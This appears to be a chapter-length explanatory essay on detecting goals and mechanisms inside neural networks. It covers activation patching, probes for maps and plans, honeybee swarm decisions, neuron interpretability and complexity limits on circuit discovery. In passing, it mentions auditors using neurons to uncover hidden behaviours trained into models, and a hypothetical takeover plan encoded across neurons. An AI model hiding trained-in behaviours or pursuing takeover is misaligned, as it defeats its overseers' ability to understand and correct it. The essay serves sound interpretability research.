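The patch in the last row copies the component along (1, 1, 0), which weights the first two units equally. Their average is 0.5 in the first run and 2.5 in the second, so the patch adds 2 to each. The change to the first unit has no effect, but the change to the second adds 4 to the output. The network now gives 5, as it would if the patch had replaced its input. But the third unit, which normally produces the whole output, still holds 1, so the patch changes the output through the second unit, a route the network never uses without the patch.

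Makelov and colleagues call this an *interpretability illusion*. It is a particular risk in automatic searches, since they accept any direction that changes the output in the right way. Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2, in a layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task with the names. Patching one direction there removed 47 per cent of the model's preference for the right name. But when they left out the part of the direction that has no effect on the rest of the network, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent, and patching the whole layer didn't weaken the preference at all. They found an even more effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

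For comparison, they tested a direction in the model's main stream of activity, which all the layers add to. Patching it reduced the preference by 141 per cent, so the model came to prefer the wrong name. When they left out the irrelevant portion, the reduction was still 127.5 per cent, so most of the effect didn't depend on that portion.

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and argue that the check is faulty. In the three-unit network, everyone agrees that the third unit carries the signal. But part of the direction for that unit has no effect on the output, because a rise of 2 in the third unit cancels a fall of 1 in the second. Without that part, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5, so by Makelov and colleagues' check, the correct answer would be an illusion too. Wu and colleagues also point out that the suspicious direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only about 4 per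 cent of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such a small effect could still matter, because several components often contribute to the same signal.

Wu and colleagues seem right that the check can't settle the question alone. But the patched network held the values (3, 2, 1), which no input produces, so it is unclear what we can learn from the patch about ordinary runs. In the two-unit network, patching the (1, 1) component produced values that also occur naturally, but copying single units produced (0, 0) or (1.41, −1.41), which no combination of g and n gives.

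Patching often produces unnatural values. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three popular methods, including a version of distributed alignment search, all moved activity away from its natural range. This can be harmless. If later layers respond only to whether a value is positive, an unusually large positive value makes no difference. But in another example, the patch changed the network's answer only by switching on a unit that was inactive for every natural input. Researchers also can't test every context, so a patch that seems harmless in all the ones they try can still change the output in another.

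Grant and colleagues partly address this problem by penalising patches that stray too far from natural activity during the search. In a language model with 7 billion weights, the penalty made the patched activity more natural without reducing accuracy. The penalty makes misleading patches less likely, but there is still no general way to tell them from harmless ones.

### How a honeybee swarm chooses a home

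Researchers have worked out much of the distributed mechanism by which honeybees choose a nest site. In spring, several thousand workers leave their hive with the queen and gather in a cluster nearby. A few hundred of the oldest bees then scout for a new home. Most bees never visit any site, and most of those that do visit only one, according to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*. Hardly any bee can therefore compare sites, yet swarms consistently agree on the best one.

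A scout that finds a site returns to the cluster and performs a *waggle dance*, which tells other scouts where the site is. Scouts dance more intensely for better sites and so attract more recruits, who may dance as well. Scouts also give dancers *stop signals*, each a head butt with a short buzzing vibration. One signal rarely has an immediate effect, but *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* describes how a dancer that receives several gives up her commitment to the site.

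The choice is complete when enough scouts, a *quorum*, are at one site. Seeley and Visscher (2004), in *Quorum sensing during nest-site selection by honeybee swarms*, tested this by putting five good nest boxes close together, so that the scouts spread out among them. The swarms then took longer to start preparing for take-off, as you would expect if scouts respond to how many others they meet at a site.

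In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, Seeley and colleagues (2011) tested which dancers receive stop signals. They put two swarms, one at a time, on an island with no natural nest sites and gave each a choice of two identical boxes. They marked scouts at one box with pink paint and scouts at the other with yellow, then filmed the dances and used a microphone to detect the signals. While the swarms were deciding, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and only 24 from scouts of their own. After the decision, the numbers were 185 and 210, so the scouts were no longer singling out dancers for the other box. Stopping all the dances at that point probably helps to gather the scouts before the swarm leaves.

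Two more swarms had only one box to consider. Before the decision, 26 per cent of their dancers received stop signals, compared with 66 per cent when there were two boxes. The researchers changed the swarm's task and saw the signals change, which is half of Craver's test. They didn't do the other half, which is to block the signals or add more. Their evidence that the signals end dances is mainly their timing. In 109 dances on three other swarms, the signals were concentrated near the end, even in long dances.

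Other researchers have added artificial stop signals, but to bees that were dancing about food. Nieh (2010), in *A Negative Feedback Signal That Is Triggered by Peril*, cites an experiment in which these signals shortened dances by 59 per cent and cut recruitment by 60 per cent. Unlike bees in a swarm, foragers mostly signal to bees visiting the *same* food source. Nieh found that they signal far more after an attack there, so the signal seems to work as a warning. Studying the signal alone would not have shown what it does in a swarm, which supports Mitchell's point about context.

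The claim that stop signals prevent deadlock between equally good sites comes from a model. Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, analyse it in detail. Let a and b be the shares of scouts committed to two sites of equal value v, and let u be the share that is uncommitted. If s is the strength of stop signalling, then

rate of change of a = vu + vua − a/v − sab.

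The four terms represent scouts that discover the site on their own, scouts recruited by dancers, scouts that give up on their own, and scouts put off by stop signals from the other side. The equation for b is the same with a and b swapped.

If the first site is slightly ahead, the stop signals remove the same number of scouts from each side, because the term sab is the same in both equations. But they also leave more scouts uncommitted, and the side with more dancers recruits more of these. Its lead grows whenever vu exceeds 1/v. For sites with v above 1, this breaks the deadlock once s exceeds 4v³/(v² − 1)².

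That threshold is about 1.7 for two sites of value 3 and about 3.6 for two sites of value 2. A swarm with s = 2 would therefore settle on one of the value-3 sites at random but stay undecided between the value-2 sites. Indecision can be useful because some scouts remain free to find somewhere better. In one of Pais and colleagues' simulations, a swarm stuck between two poor sites chose a third, better site after its scouts discovered it.

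The variables a and b are totals over hundreds of bees, so removing one scout would hardly change the result. Seeley and colleagues could tell the two sides apart because scouts from each box were marked with a different colour of paint. To test the model more directly, someone could play artificial stop signals to the dancers for one box and see whether the swarm moved into the other.

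## What has been found inside neural networks that pursue goals?

Artificial neural networks are much easier to experiment on than animals. Researchers had to dab paint on honeybee scouts to follow them through a swarm, and nobody can record every neuron in a rat. In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit, overwrite any of them in the middle of a run, and restart from exactly the same point. Several teams have used these methods to look for targets, plans and maps inside networks that behave as if they had goals. Finding such information has usually been easier than showing that the network acts on it.

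### Targets and plans that researchers can edit

In 2023 Alexander Turner and colleagues examined a network that steers a cartoon mouse through mazes. Other researchers had trained it by rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always near the top right-hand corner. When the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The two goals had led to much the same behaviour in training, so researchers had to move the cheese to find that the network had learned a bit of both.

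The network receives the maze as a picture. Each layer has many *channels*, and each channel is a grid of units that roughly matches the layout of the maze. In one layer about halfway through, Turner and colleagues found eleven channels that tracked where the cheese was. When they raised the activity of a single unit in one of these channels, the mouse tended to head for the matching place in the maze, even though there was no cheese there. They also recorded the layer's activity in the same maze with and without cheese. When they subtracted the difference from the layer's activity, the mouse mostly behaved as if the cheese were not there.

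So the network uses these channels to find the cheese, but the edits gave only partial control over the mouse. That isn't surprising, since editing one channel leaves ten others still indicating where the real cheese is. The channels also track only the cheese, so the mouse's tendency to go to the corner must come from elsewhere in the network.

A network that represents where to go may not have a plan for getting there. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible. The network had learned by trial and error, with no built-in planning procedure.

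Bush and colleagues trained *probes*, small models that read a piece of information out of a network's internal activity. For every square on the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if at all. Another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows, these predictions form a route for the player and a route for each box. The probes were *linear*, meaning they only added up the activity of different units with fixed weights, so they could hardly have worked out the routes by themselves.

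The network does several rounds of internal computation before each move, and the arrows became more accurate over these rounds. In some levels, the arrows first marked a route for a box that wouldn't work, then changed to another route before the player had touched the box. Routes also grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares until they met.

To test whether the network follows these routes, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short way and a long way round, then added activity corresponding to arrows along the long way. In most of these levels, the player went the long way or pushed the box along it. The same edit with vectors from random probes worked much less often. This is better evidence than the maze edits because the team wrote a whole route into the network and the player usually followed it.

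TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes evidence that Claude, Anthropic's language model, plans ahead even though it writes one word at a time. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude a line of verse ending in "grab it", and it answered with a line ending in "rabbit". They found activity corresponding to "rabbit" at the break between the lines, before Claude had written any of the second one. They had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

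Jack Lindsey and colleagues then changed this activity. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added activity for "green", it wrote a line that made sense and ended in "green", though it no longer rhymed. The rest of the line also changed to lead up to the new ending. This is a small case of plasticity, because Claude found different words to reach whichever ending was in place. The goal is modest, though, because it lies only one line ahead and Claude has finished with it a few words later.

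### A map of the grid

In the study with the rotated and reflected mazes, Arghal and colleagues looked for a map inside GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model with about 20 billion weights. The model received each grid as text, one symbol per square, and wrote out some reasoning before every move. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15, and from empty rooms to mazes with a single route. Every move the model made in the empty rooms was one of the best available, but in the densest mazes only two-thirds were.

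The researchers showed the model the whole grid because, in early tests with hidden squares, it kept doubling back and walking into dead ends it had already seen. This behavior would have made it hard to tell whether the model lacked the goal or the ability to reach it.

To recover the map, Arghal and colleagues recorded activity in a middle layer just before the model began to reason. A probe took this activity and the coordinates of one square, and classified the square as a wall, the target, the model's own position or empty. Repeating this for every square produces a complete map. A non-linear probe, which can combine its inputs in more complicated ways than adding them up, labelled about 70 per cent of squares correctly, and did best on 11-by-11 grids, with 75.7 per cent. A linear probe reached about 39 per cent at most.

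The maps were blurry: the probe nearly always labelled the target's real square as the target, but it also gave neighbouring squares that label. The precision and recall in Arghal and colleagues' charts imply that it marked roughly a dozen squares as the target on the largest grids. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that the model represents locations only coarsely. Some of the blur may come from the probe, though. A grid has one target and dozens of empty squares, so they repeated examples of the rarer labels in the training data until all the labels were equally common. A probe trained this way will tend to label uncertain squares as the target. When it had to pick a single square, it was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids.

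A map like this could explain some of the model's mistakes. If the model thinks the target is further left than it really is, moving left may be a sensible thing to do. Arghal and colleagues therefore worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with what the model did:

| Grid size | Moves that were best on the true grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Mistakes that were best on the decoded map |
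|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 by 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 by 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 by 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 by 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's mistakes would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. Some of these matches are due to chance. In an almost empty room, about two of the four possible moves are usually right, so nearly half of the mistakes would be right on a map of an unrelated room. In a maze with a single route, only one move is right, so about a quarter would be right on a map of an unrelated maze. With the decoded maps, the share was 88.4 per cent in the emptiest rooms where the model made any mistakes, and 37.4 per cent in the densest mazes. Both are higher than these rough estimates of chance, so the decoded maps seem to capture something about why the model goes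 wrong.

The true grid still fits the model's moves better than the decoded map does, though only slightly on the largest grids. One possible reason is that the probe reads the activity before the model reasons, and the model can look at the grid again while it reasons. Arghal and colleagues suggest another, which is that the decoded map locates the target only roughly, and picking a single square ignores that uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate squares, the decoded maps fitted the moves better than the true grid did. But each extra candidate gives a move another chance to count as correct, so some improvement was to be expected.

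They also tried to read out the model's next ten moves. Their probe had to predict all ten at once, so it couldn't build a route step by step from its own earlier answers. It got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time using activity from before the model reasoned, and 66.5 per cent using activity from afterwards. For longer stretches, the activity from before the reasoning was more useful, and the probe used it to predict all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases. Random guessing would manage 0.1 per cent, but that is an easy score to beat because routes often run straight for several squares.

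The probe's accuracy in reading the map also fell after reasoning, from 75 per cent to 60. Arghal and colleagues think the model keeps a rough map and a rough route at first, then concentrates on the next move. The numbers fit that explanation, but the model may still contain information that the probe can no longer read.

### Reading information and changing it

None of these results shows that GPT-OSS-20B uses the map. A large probe trained on only the text of the grid, with no language model involved, could learn to name the best move, because the text contains everything needed to work it out. In that case, the probe would be doing all the planning. The more powerful a probe is, the harder it is to tell how much of the planning it does itself. Arghal and colleagues checked for this by trying plan probes of three sizes. The medium-sized probe did best overall, which is some evidence that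 the probes weren't solving the grids themselves.

A failed probe can mislead too. Arghal and colleagues conclude from their linear probe's poor score that the model stores the map in a non-linear form. But the linear probe could not have produced an accurate map however the model stored it, even if the model kept the target's row and column as two plain numbers. To tell whether a square holds the target, a probe has to compare the square's coordinates with the target's. A linear probe only computes a sum with fixed weights, which can't make this comparison for every square.

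Something similar happened in research on the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves. In 2023 they reported that non-linear probes could read the state of the board from the model's activity, while linear probes did poorly. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes worked well when used to identify which pieces belonged to the player about to move, rather than which were black and which were white. The researchers also changed the board recorded inside the model, and its predictions changed to match.

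Arghal and colleagues tried the same step with activation patching, copying internal activity from one run into another. They made pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed only in the position of the model or the target, chosen so that no move was right in both. They used only pairs that the model had handled correctly, so that a lack of ability couldn't affect the result. They patched three layers, one at a time. They tried patching the whole text of the grid, only the squares that differed, and the points just before and just after the reasoning. In 456 attempts, the model's move never changed.

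The move did change when they patched every layer at once, but only at the grid's own symbols or at the point immediately before the answer. As a control, they patched between grids that called for the same move. The move stayed the same in all 144 attempts, so patching doesn't simply scramble the model.

Arghal and colleagues conclude that the information is spread over many layers. That is plausible, and the comparison with a room that has two thermostats fits well, because if you patch one layer, the model can still read the original grid from the others. The success with all the layers is less informative, because both ways of patching them would probably work whether or not the model had anything like a map. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is almost the same as giving it the other grid to read, and replacing everything at the point before the answer is almost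 the same as copying the other answer.

Patching a block of neighbouring layers and then shrinking the block until the effect disappeared would narrow this down. Arghal and colleagues describe their patching experiments as preliminary and leave the causal question open. So far, the Sokoban network is the better example of a network that follows an internal plan, because we can read the map inside GPT-OSS-20B but don't know what the model does with it.

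### Detours for a useless key

GPT-OSS-20B was told to reach the target in as few steps as possible. In some grids a locked door blocked the way, so the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. Fetching the key looks like a subgoal of reaching the target. If the key were only a means to the target, the model should have ignored it when there was no door.

Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key where it was. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another set of grids, two equally short routes led to the target, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the target in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent in the same grids without a key, but that difference could easily be chance.

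The model seems to pursue keys slightly for their own sake, by the test that Kenton and colleagues use to separate ends from means. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it learned from text about games to associate keys with progress, and that the instructions don't always override this association. But the same instructions explained how keys open doors and stressed that the key has to come first, so the model may instead have fetched the key because it over-applied this advice or because it expected a door.

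You could test these explanations by calling the key a pebble or deleting the paragraph about doors. The decoded map doesn't help, because the probe had no label for keys. For now, "it wants to reach the target" describes the model's usual behavior well but doesn't predict the detours.

### What individual neurons do

Researchers could decide more easily what to patch if they knew what the individual units did. For several years most of them assumed that this was hopeless for single *neurons*, the units that make up much of a network. The best-known example of a *polysemantic* neuron, one that responds to several unrelated things, was in an image model and responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of them. The small network that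 stored its goal and the state of the lights across two units worked similarly. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* takes this view, and adds that what a neuron contributes depends on the context.

Many researchers therefore trained a second network, such as a *sparse autoencoder*, to separate the neurons' activity into cleaner pieces, and studied those pieces instead of the neurons themselves.

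In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who had helped introduce the original example, argued that this had been a mistake. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* says that the neuron detects V shapes, which cats' faces and the fronts of cars have in common. It also reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original image model made sense, but nearly all did when a model of the same size was trained on the same data with more modern design features. When Cammarata trained smaller versions, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If superposition were the explanation, you would expect neurons in a smaller network to combine more unrelated things.

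Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. A similar project at OpenAI in 2023 found only 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, but the two figures don't measure the same thing, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison because it reports results for the same model, GPT-2 XL. The figure for that model rose from 1.7 per cent to about 70 per cent in a sample of 500 neurons. The network hadn't changed, so the rise must come from better tools or a more generous definition of "one job", and probably from both.

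The main disagreement is over what counts as a single meaning for a neuron. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy" and grew during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata counts this as one job with offshoots. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. The disagreement is hard to settle by looking at what makes a neuron fire, because a clever enough observer can find something in common between almost any two things.

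In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), an Anthropic study, Shone and Dunlap instead look at what neurons add to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it contributes "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. So a neuron can respond to a mixture of things and still have a simple effect on the output, which may be why both sides have found evidence for their views.

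Other results favour working with neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that describing what a model is doing takes no more neurons than sparse-autoencoder units. Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that switching off the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activity each time a model ran raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Using the study's short descriptions of neurons, another model could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. However, the comparison was with random text, which is easy to tell apart from a passage on a specific topic such as Colorado. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

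A result about facts may be the most useful one for finding goals. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. Knowledge can therefore be spread across many neurons and still be readable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they use individual neurons to steer models, which works about as well as methods that need extra training. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models.

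A goal could be spread over neurons in the same way, but knowing what each neuron does wouldn't be enough to find it. You can describe any one of the 200 metal strips in a sentence, but you still have to work out that together they keep the room warm. Neurons interact in far more complicated ways than the strips do, and Nanda worries that the important part may lie in the combinations. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects becomes part of a plan to take over the world only when it fires together with something that represents socks.

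## Could a mechanism be impossible to find even in principle?

There is a simple argument that investigators can always find a mechanism if they keep going. Suppose a system has a finite number of parts, and you can measure every part and set it to any state. For each part, you can try every combination of states of the parts that affect it and record how it responds. Doing this for every part gives you a complete causal description of the system. You can use it to calculate what the system would do under any intervention, so the description must include whatever mechanism the system has.

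This can take surprisingly few tests. A chip with 3,510 transistors has more possible states than anyone could test, but each transistor has only three terminals. If every terminal can be at a high or a low voltage, there are eight combinations to test for each transistor, or about 28,000 in total. Being able to set every part also solves the problem of the hidden coin that made two different systems respond alike in every experiment, because the coin is one of the parts.

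*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells a story by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik in which an engineer traces a radio's transistors, resistors and capacitors, draws the circuit diagram, and then understands the radio well enough to build another. A biologist in the same story gets a hundred radios, removes one transistor from each, and notes which ones buzz.

A neural network meets the argument's conditions, although no animal does with present tools. But a complete description isn't necessarily the mechanism anyone was looking for. An engineer can read the radio's diagram because engineers already know what an amplifier looks like, but nobody can read a language model's weights this way. If you call the whole file of weights the mechanism, then you can always find it, but you still won't know which parts of the file produce the goal-directed behavior.

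### The Donkey Kong transistor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers already understand completely. The chip belongs to the family used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an early Atari games console. Another team had removed the casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run old games. Jonas and Kording treated three of them, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were an animal's behaviours.

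They removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each of the three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each stopped some games but not others. Transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, and the chip follows whatever instructions it reads from memory. Most of what makes the game Donkey Kong is in the cartridge, so it would be misleading to call a transistor that only Donkey Kong needed the Donkey Kong transistor.

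Recordings from the chip were misleading too. How often some transistors switched on depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although Jonas and Kording knew that these transistors had no direct connection with brightness. A statistical method for tracing influences between regions correctly identified some of them, but in Pitfall it missed the influence of the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, on the chip's other small stores. Another method, which summarises the activity of all the transistors in a few patterns, detected the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. None of these methods produced the explanation that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next.

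This experiment shows that perfect data and standard methods can fail to reveal a mechanism, but not that nobody can find it, since the chip's designers knew how it worked before it existed. It was also a difficult test of those methods, because starting a video game involves many different operations. Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as the same sum. They also think the right structure would be fairly easy to test if someone could guess it. The devaluation experiments on rats had a narrow task and a definite hypothesis, which is probably why lesions to the striatum were more informative than lesions to the chip.

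### Does the network count?

More than one explanation of a network may pass every test investigators apply. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. Several circuits could each reproduce a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When the researchers started from algorithms and looked for matches in a network, several algorithms matched perfectly, and a single algorithm could match in several places. The search was exhaustive, so the ambiguity didn't come from a lack of data.

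A network that controls a staircase light shows how this can happen. The stairs have a switch at each end, and the light should be on when exactly one switch is up. The network has two units and turns the light on when the first unit's value minus the second's is 1.

| Switches up | First unit | Second unit | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | off |
| One | 1 | 0 | on |
| Both | 1 | 1 | off |

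You could say that the first unit detects whether at least one switch is up, the second detects whether both are, and the light comes on if the first condition holds and the second doesn't. You could also say that the two units together count the switches that are up, and the light comes on if the count is one. Both descriptions correctly predict what the light will do if you copy the values of both units from one run into another.

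The explanation that the light comes on whenever the two units differ also fits every row of the table, but an intervention rules it out. If you copy the first unit's value from a run with no switches up into a run with both up, the units hold 0 and 1. They differ, but the light stays off because 0 minus 1 isn't 1. This intervention doesn't rule out the explanation that the network counts.

The two surviving descriptions don't conflict, since the one about counting just leaves out some detail. Ma and Kanai point out that you can describe a heart as a pump, a hormone-producing organ or an electrical oscillator, and that this variety doesn't make the heart an invention of the observer. Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique, or only has to let people predict and control the network. For people who want a single explanation, they discuss stricter criteria, including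 combining several complementary tests.

It seems reasonable to accept two explanations if they predict the same behaviour from the network in every situation, but it is riskier if their predictions match only in the situations anyone has tested. Two circuits might both reproduce a network's behaviour in a thousand mazes but differ in the next, so investigators would need further interventions to find out which circuit the network relies on. Even then, people may still disagree about whether a network "represents" its goal, because the answer may depend on how much detail they want, as it does for whether the staircase network counts.

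### A mapping that does all the work

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system carries out every computation of a certain simple kind, if you can choose freely what its states stand for. Ma and Kanai give a more recent example, a changing voltage that could be read as Beethoven's Fifth, as the same music backwards and upside down, or as stock-market prices. They reply that a real mechanism determines what would happen after an intervention, as well as the states that actually occur, and that you can't use a reading made up afterwards to predict the effects of an intervention.

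Causal abstraction seems to follow this advice, because it requires a network and an algorithm to respond to interventions in matching ways. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this isn't enough. Where Geiger and colleagues only rotate a layer's activity, Sutter and colleagues allow any reversible mapping, however complicated. They show that you can then match a network to any algorithm for the task it performs, under five assumptions:

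- You could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of sentences.
- No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activity.
- In every layer, there is some pattern of activity that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

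Sutter and colleagues accept that the second and third assumptions fail in some networks, but think they are reasonable for many. The result holds because every input produces a different pattern of activity in every layer, so a complicated enough mapping can identify the input and calculate whatever the algorithm would have calculated. When researchers swap one of the algorithm's variables, the mapping can find a pattern of activity that makes the network give the required answer. The algorithm is then in the mapping rather than the network, just as a codebook that translated the weather forecast into *Hamlet* would have to contain the play.

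Flexible mappings did well in experiments too. In the task with two pairs of objects, they gave a nearly perfect match in every layer, including the third, where rotations do badly, so the result no longer showed where the network made its comparisons. The match exceeded 80 per cent even in an untrained network with random weights.

The researchers then tested language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. The models had to name the recipient in sentences like the one about Mary, John and the milk. The smaller models never learned to do this, but flexible mappings could still match them to an algorithm for the task, and could even match models with random weights to it perfectly.

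Researchers therefore have to restrict the mapping, and they need a better reason than that the results look sensible. They usually allow only linear mappings, such as rotations, partly because a unit in the next layer typically starts by adding up its inputs with fixed weights, so it can immediately use information that lies along a single direction. But there is good evidence that networks store some information in more complicated ways. Sutter and colleagues found that the linear mapping's score rose during training roughly as the largest model learned the task, while a flexible mapping scored almost perfectly throughout. They therefore lean towards linear mappings, but admit that they can't formalize this intuition. Even the linear mapping sometimes scored better than the model itself, so it may have learned part of the task.

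Requiring a mapping to work on new inputs seems a better restriction. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible mapping on sentences with names it had not seen in training, it scored poorly, as you would expect if it had memorised what to do with particular names. This check isn't foolproof, because flexible mappings did work on new sentences with familiar names. Researchers can also search an untrained network, as Geiger and colleagues did, and distrust any kind of mapping that succeeds there. Both checks help to show how much of the success comes from the mapping rather than the network, which was also hard to tell with powerful probes.

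### Thirty-six years for fifty parts

The search for a mechanism might also take too long. Suppose a system has 50 parts, and you want the smallest group of them that can produce some behaviour without the rest. Each part is either in the group or out of it, so there are 2^50 possible groups, or about 10^15. At a million tests a second, testing them all would take about 36 years. With 60 parts it would take more than 36,000 years, and a large language model can have over a million neurons.

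*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines whether there is a much faster method than testing every group, for networks made of ordinary layers of neurons. It proves that finding a group of at most a given size that reproduces the network's output for one input is *NP-complete*. You can check a proposed group quickly, but no known method always finds one without the time growing explosively as networks get bigger, and most computer scientists doubt that any method can.

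The problem is harder still if the group has to give the right output for *every* input, because even checking a proposed group may then mean going through all the inputs. The problem is also hard for networks with few layers, and accepting an approximate answer doesn't help much, at least if you want a guarantee that the group is close to the smallest possible. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, rejects the popular idea that artificial networks must be easy to explain because we can observe and change everything in them.

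Much of this difficulty comes from looking for the smallest group. It is easier to find a group that produces the behaviour and includes at least one neuron it can't do without. You can start with the whole network, remove neurons one at a time until the behaviour stops, and then put the last one back. For 50 neurons, this takes at most 50 tests, but the group may still contain many that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues call such a group *quasi-minimal* and prove that finding one for a given input is always feasible. They suggest that a popular automatic method gives interesting results because it suits this easier problem. That would also explain why the circuits it finds often contain unnecessary parts or fail on inputs outside the original test.

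The proofs also concern the hardest cases, and trained networks might be easier to analyze. Good general-purpose programs exist for some NP-complete problems, and Adolfi and colleagues show that several circuit problems could be translated into a form these programs can handle. But they think the evidence so far counts against trained networks being easy in general. Testing every group takes a finite time, so computing time alone can't make a mechanism inaccessible in principle as we have defined it.

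In a theorem published in 1953, Henry Gordon Rice showed that no single method can tell, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has some property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem concerns programs that can use unlimited memory and run forever, so it doesn't rule out a reliable test for whether a finite system pursues a certain goal. A finite system with no randomness and no changing input must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. With ten yes-or-no parts, this happens within 1,024 steps. If the inputs can change, you can check every combination of state and input, as long as there are finitely many.

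Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works for all programs, so it doesn't imply that any particular program is impossible to understand. It is also about what programs do, not how they do it. For finite systems, it is only a warning that checking may be impractical, because each extra yes-or-no part doubles the number of states you might have to check. Cryptography suggests that a designer could also hide structure in a system so that nobody could find it in any reasonable time.

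### Two tasks and a thousand sets of weights

Rajcic and Søgaard trained two classifiers, one linear and one non-linear, to predict from a network's weights which of two tasks it had learned. Neither succeeded, even with up to 1,000 networks to train on. Each task was to separate two clouds of random points, which were far enough apart that every network was sure to learn its task.

Rajcic and Søgaard attribute the difficulty to the many different sets of weights that can do the same task. A small example shows why this is a problem for a simple classifier. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b. The product ab must be 6 for one task and −6 for the other.

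| Task | a | b | a × b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 6 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Multiply by 6 | −2 | −3 | 6 |
| Multiply by −6 | 2 | −3 | −6 |
| Multiply by −6 | −2 | 3 | −6 |

Both values of a occur in both tasks, and so do both values of b, so you can't learn anything about the task from either weight alone. No weighted sum of the two separates the tasks either, although their product separates them perfectly. In larger networks, you can also swap two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, without changing what the network does. A layer of 16 neurons has about 21 trillion possible orders. A non-linear classifier could in principle learn to ignore the order and multiply the right weights, but a thousand examples may not be enough.

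The experiment therefore shows mainly that raw weights are a poor input for simple classifiers. It is also weak evidence about goals, because a network that sorts points into two groups doesn't steer towards an outcome or compensate for disturbances. A more relevant experiment would train networks to head for different targets, and would use classifiers that treat two networks as the same if they differ only in the order of their neurons.

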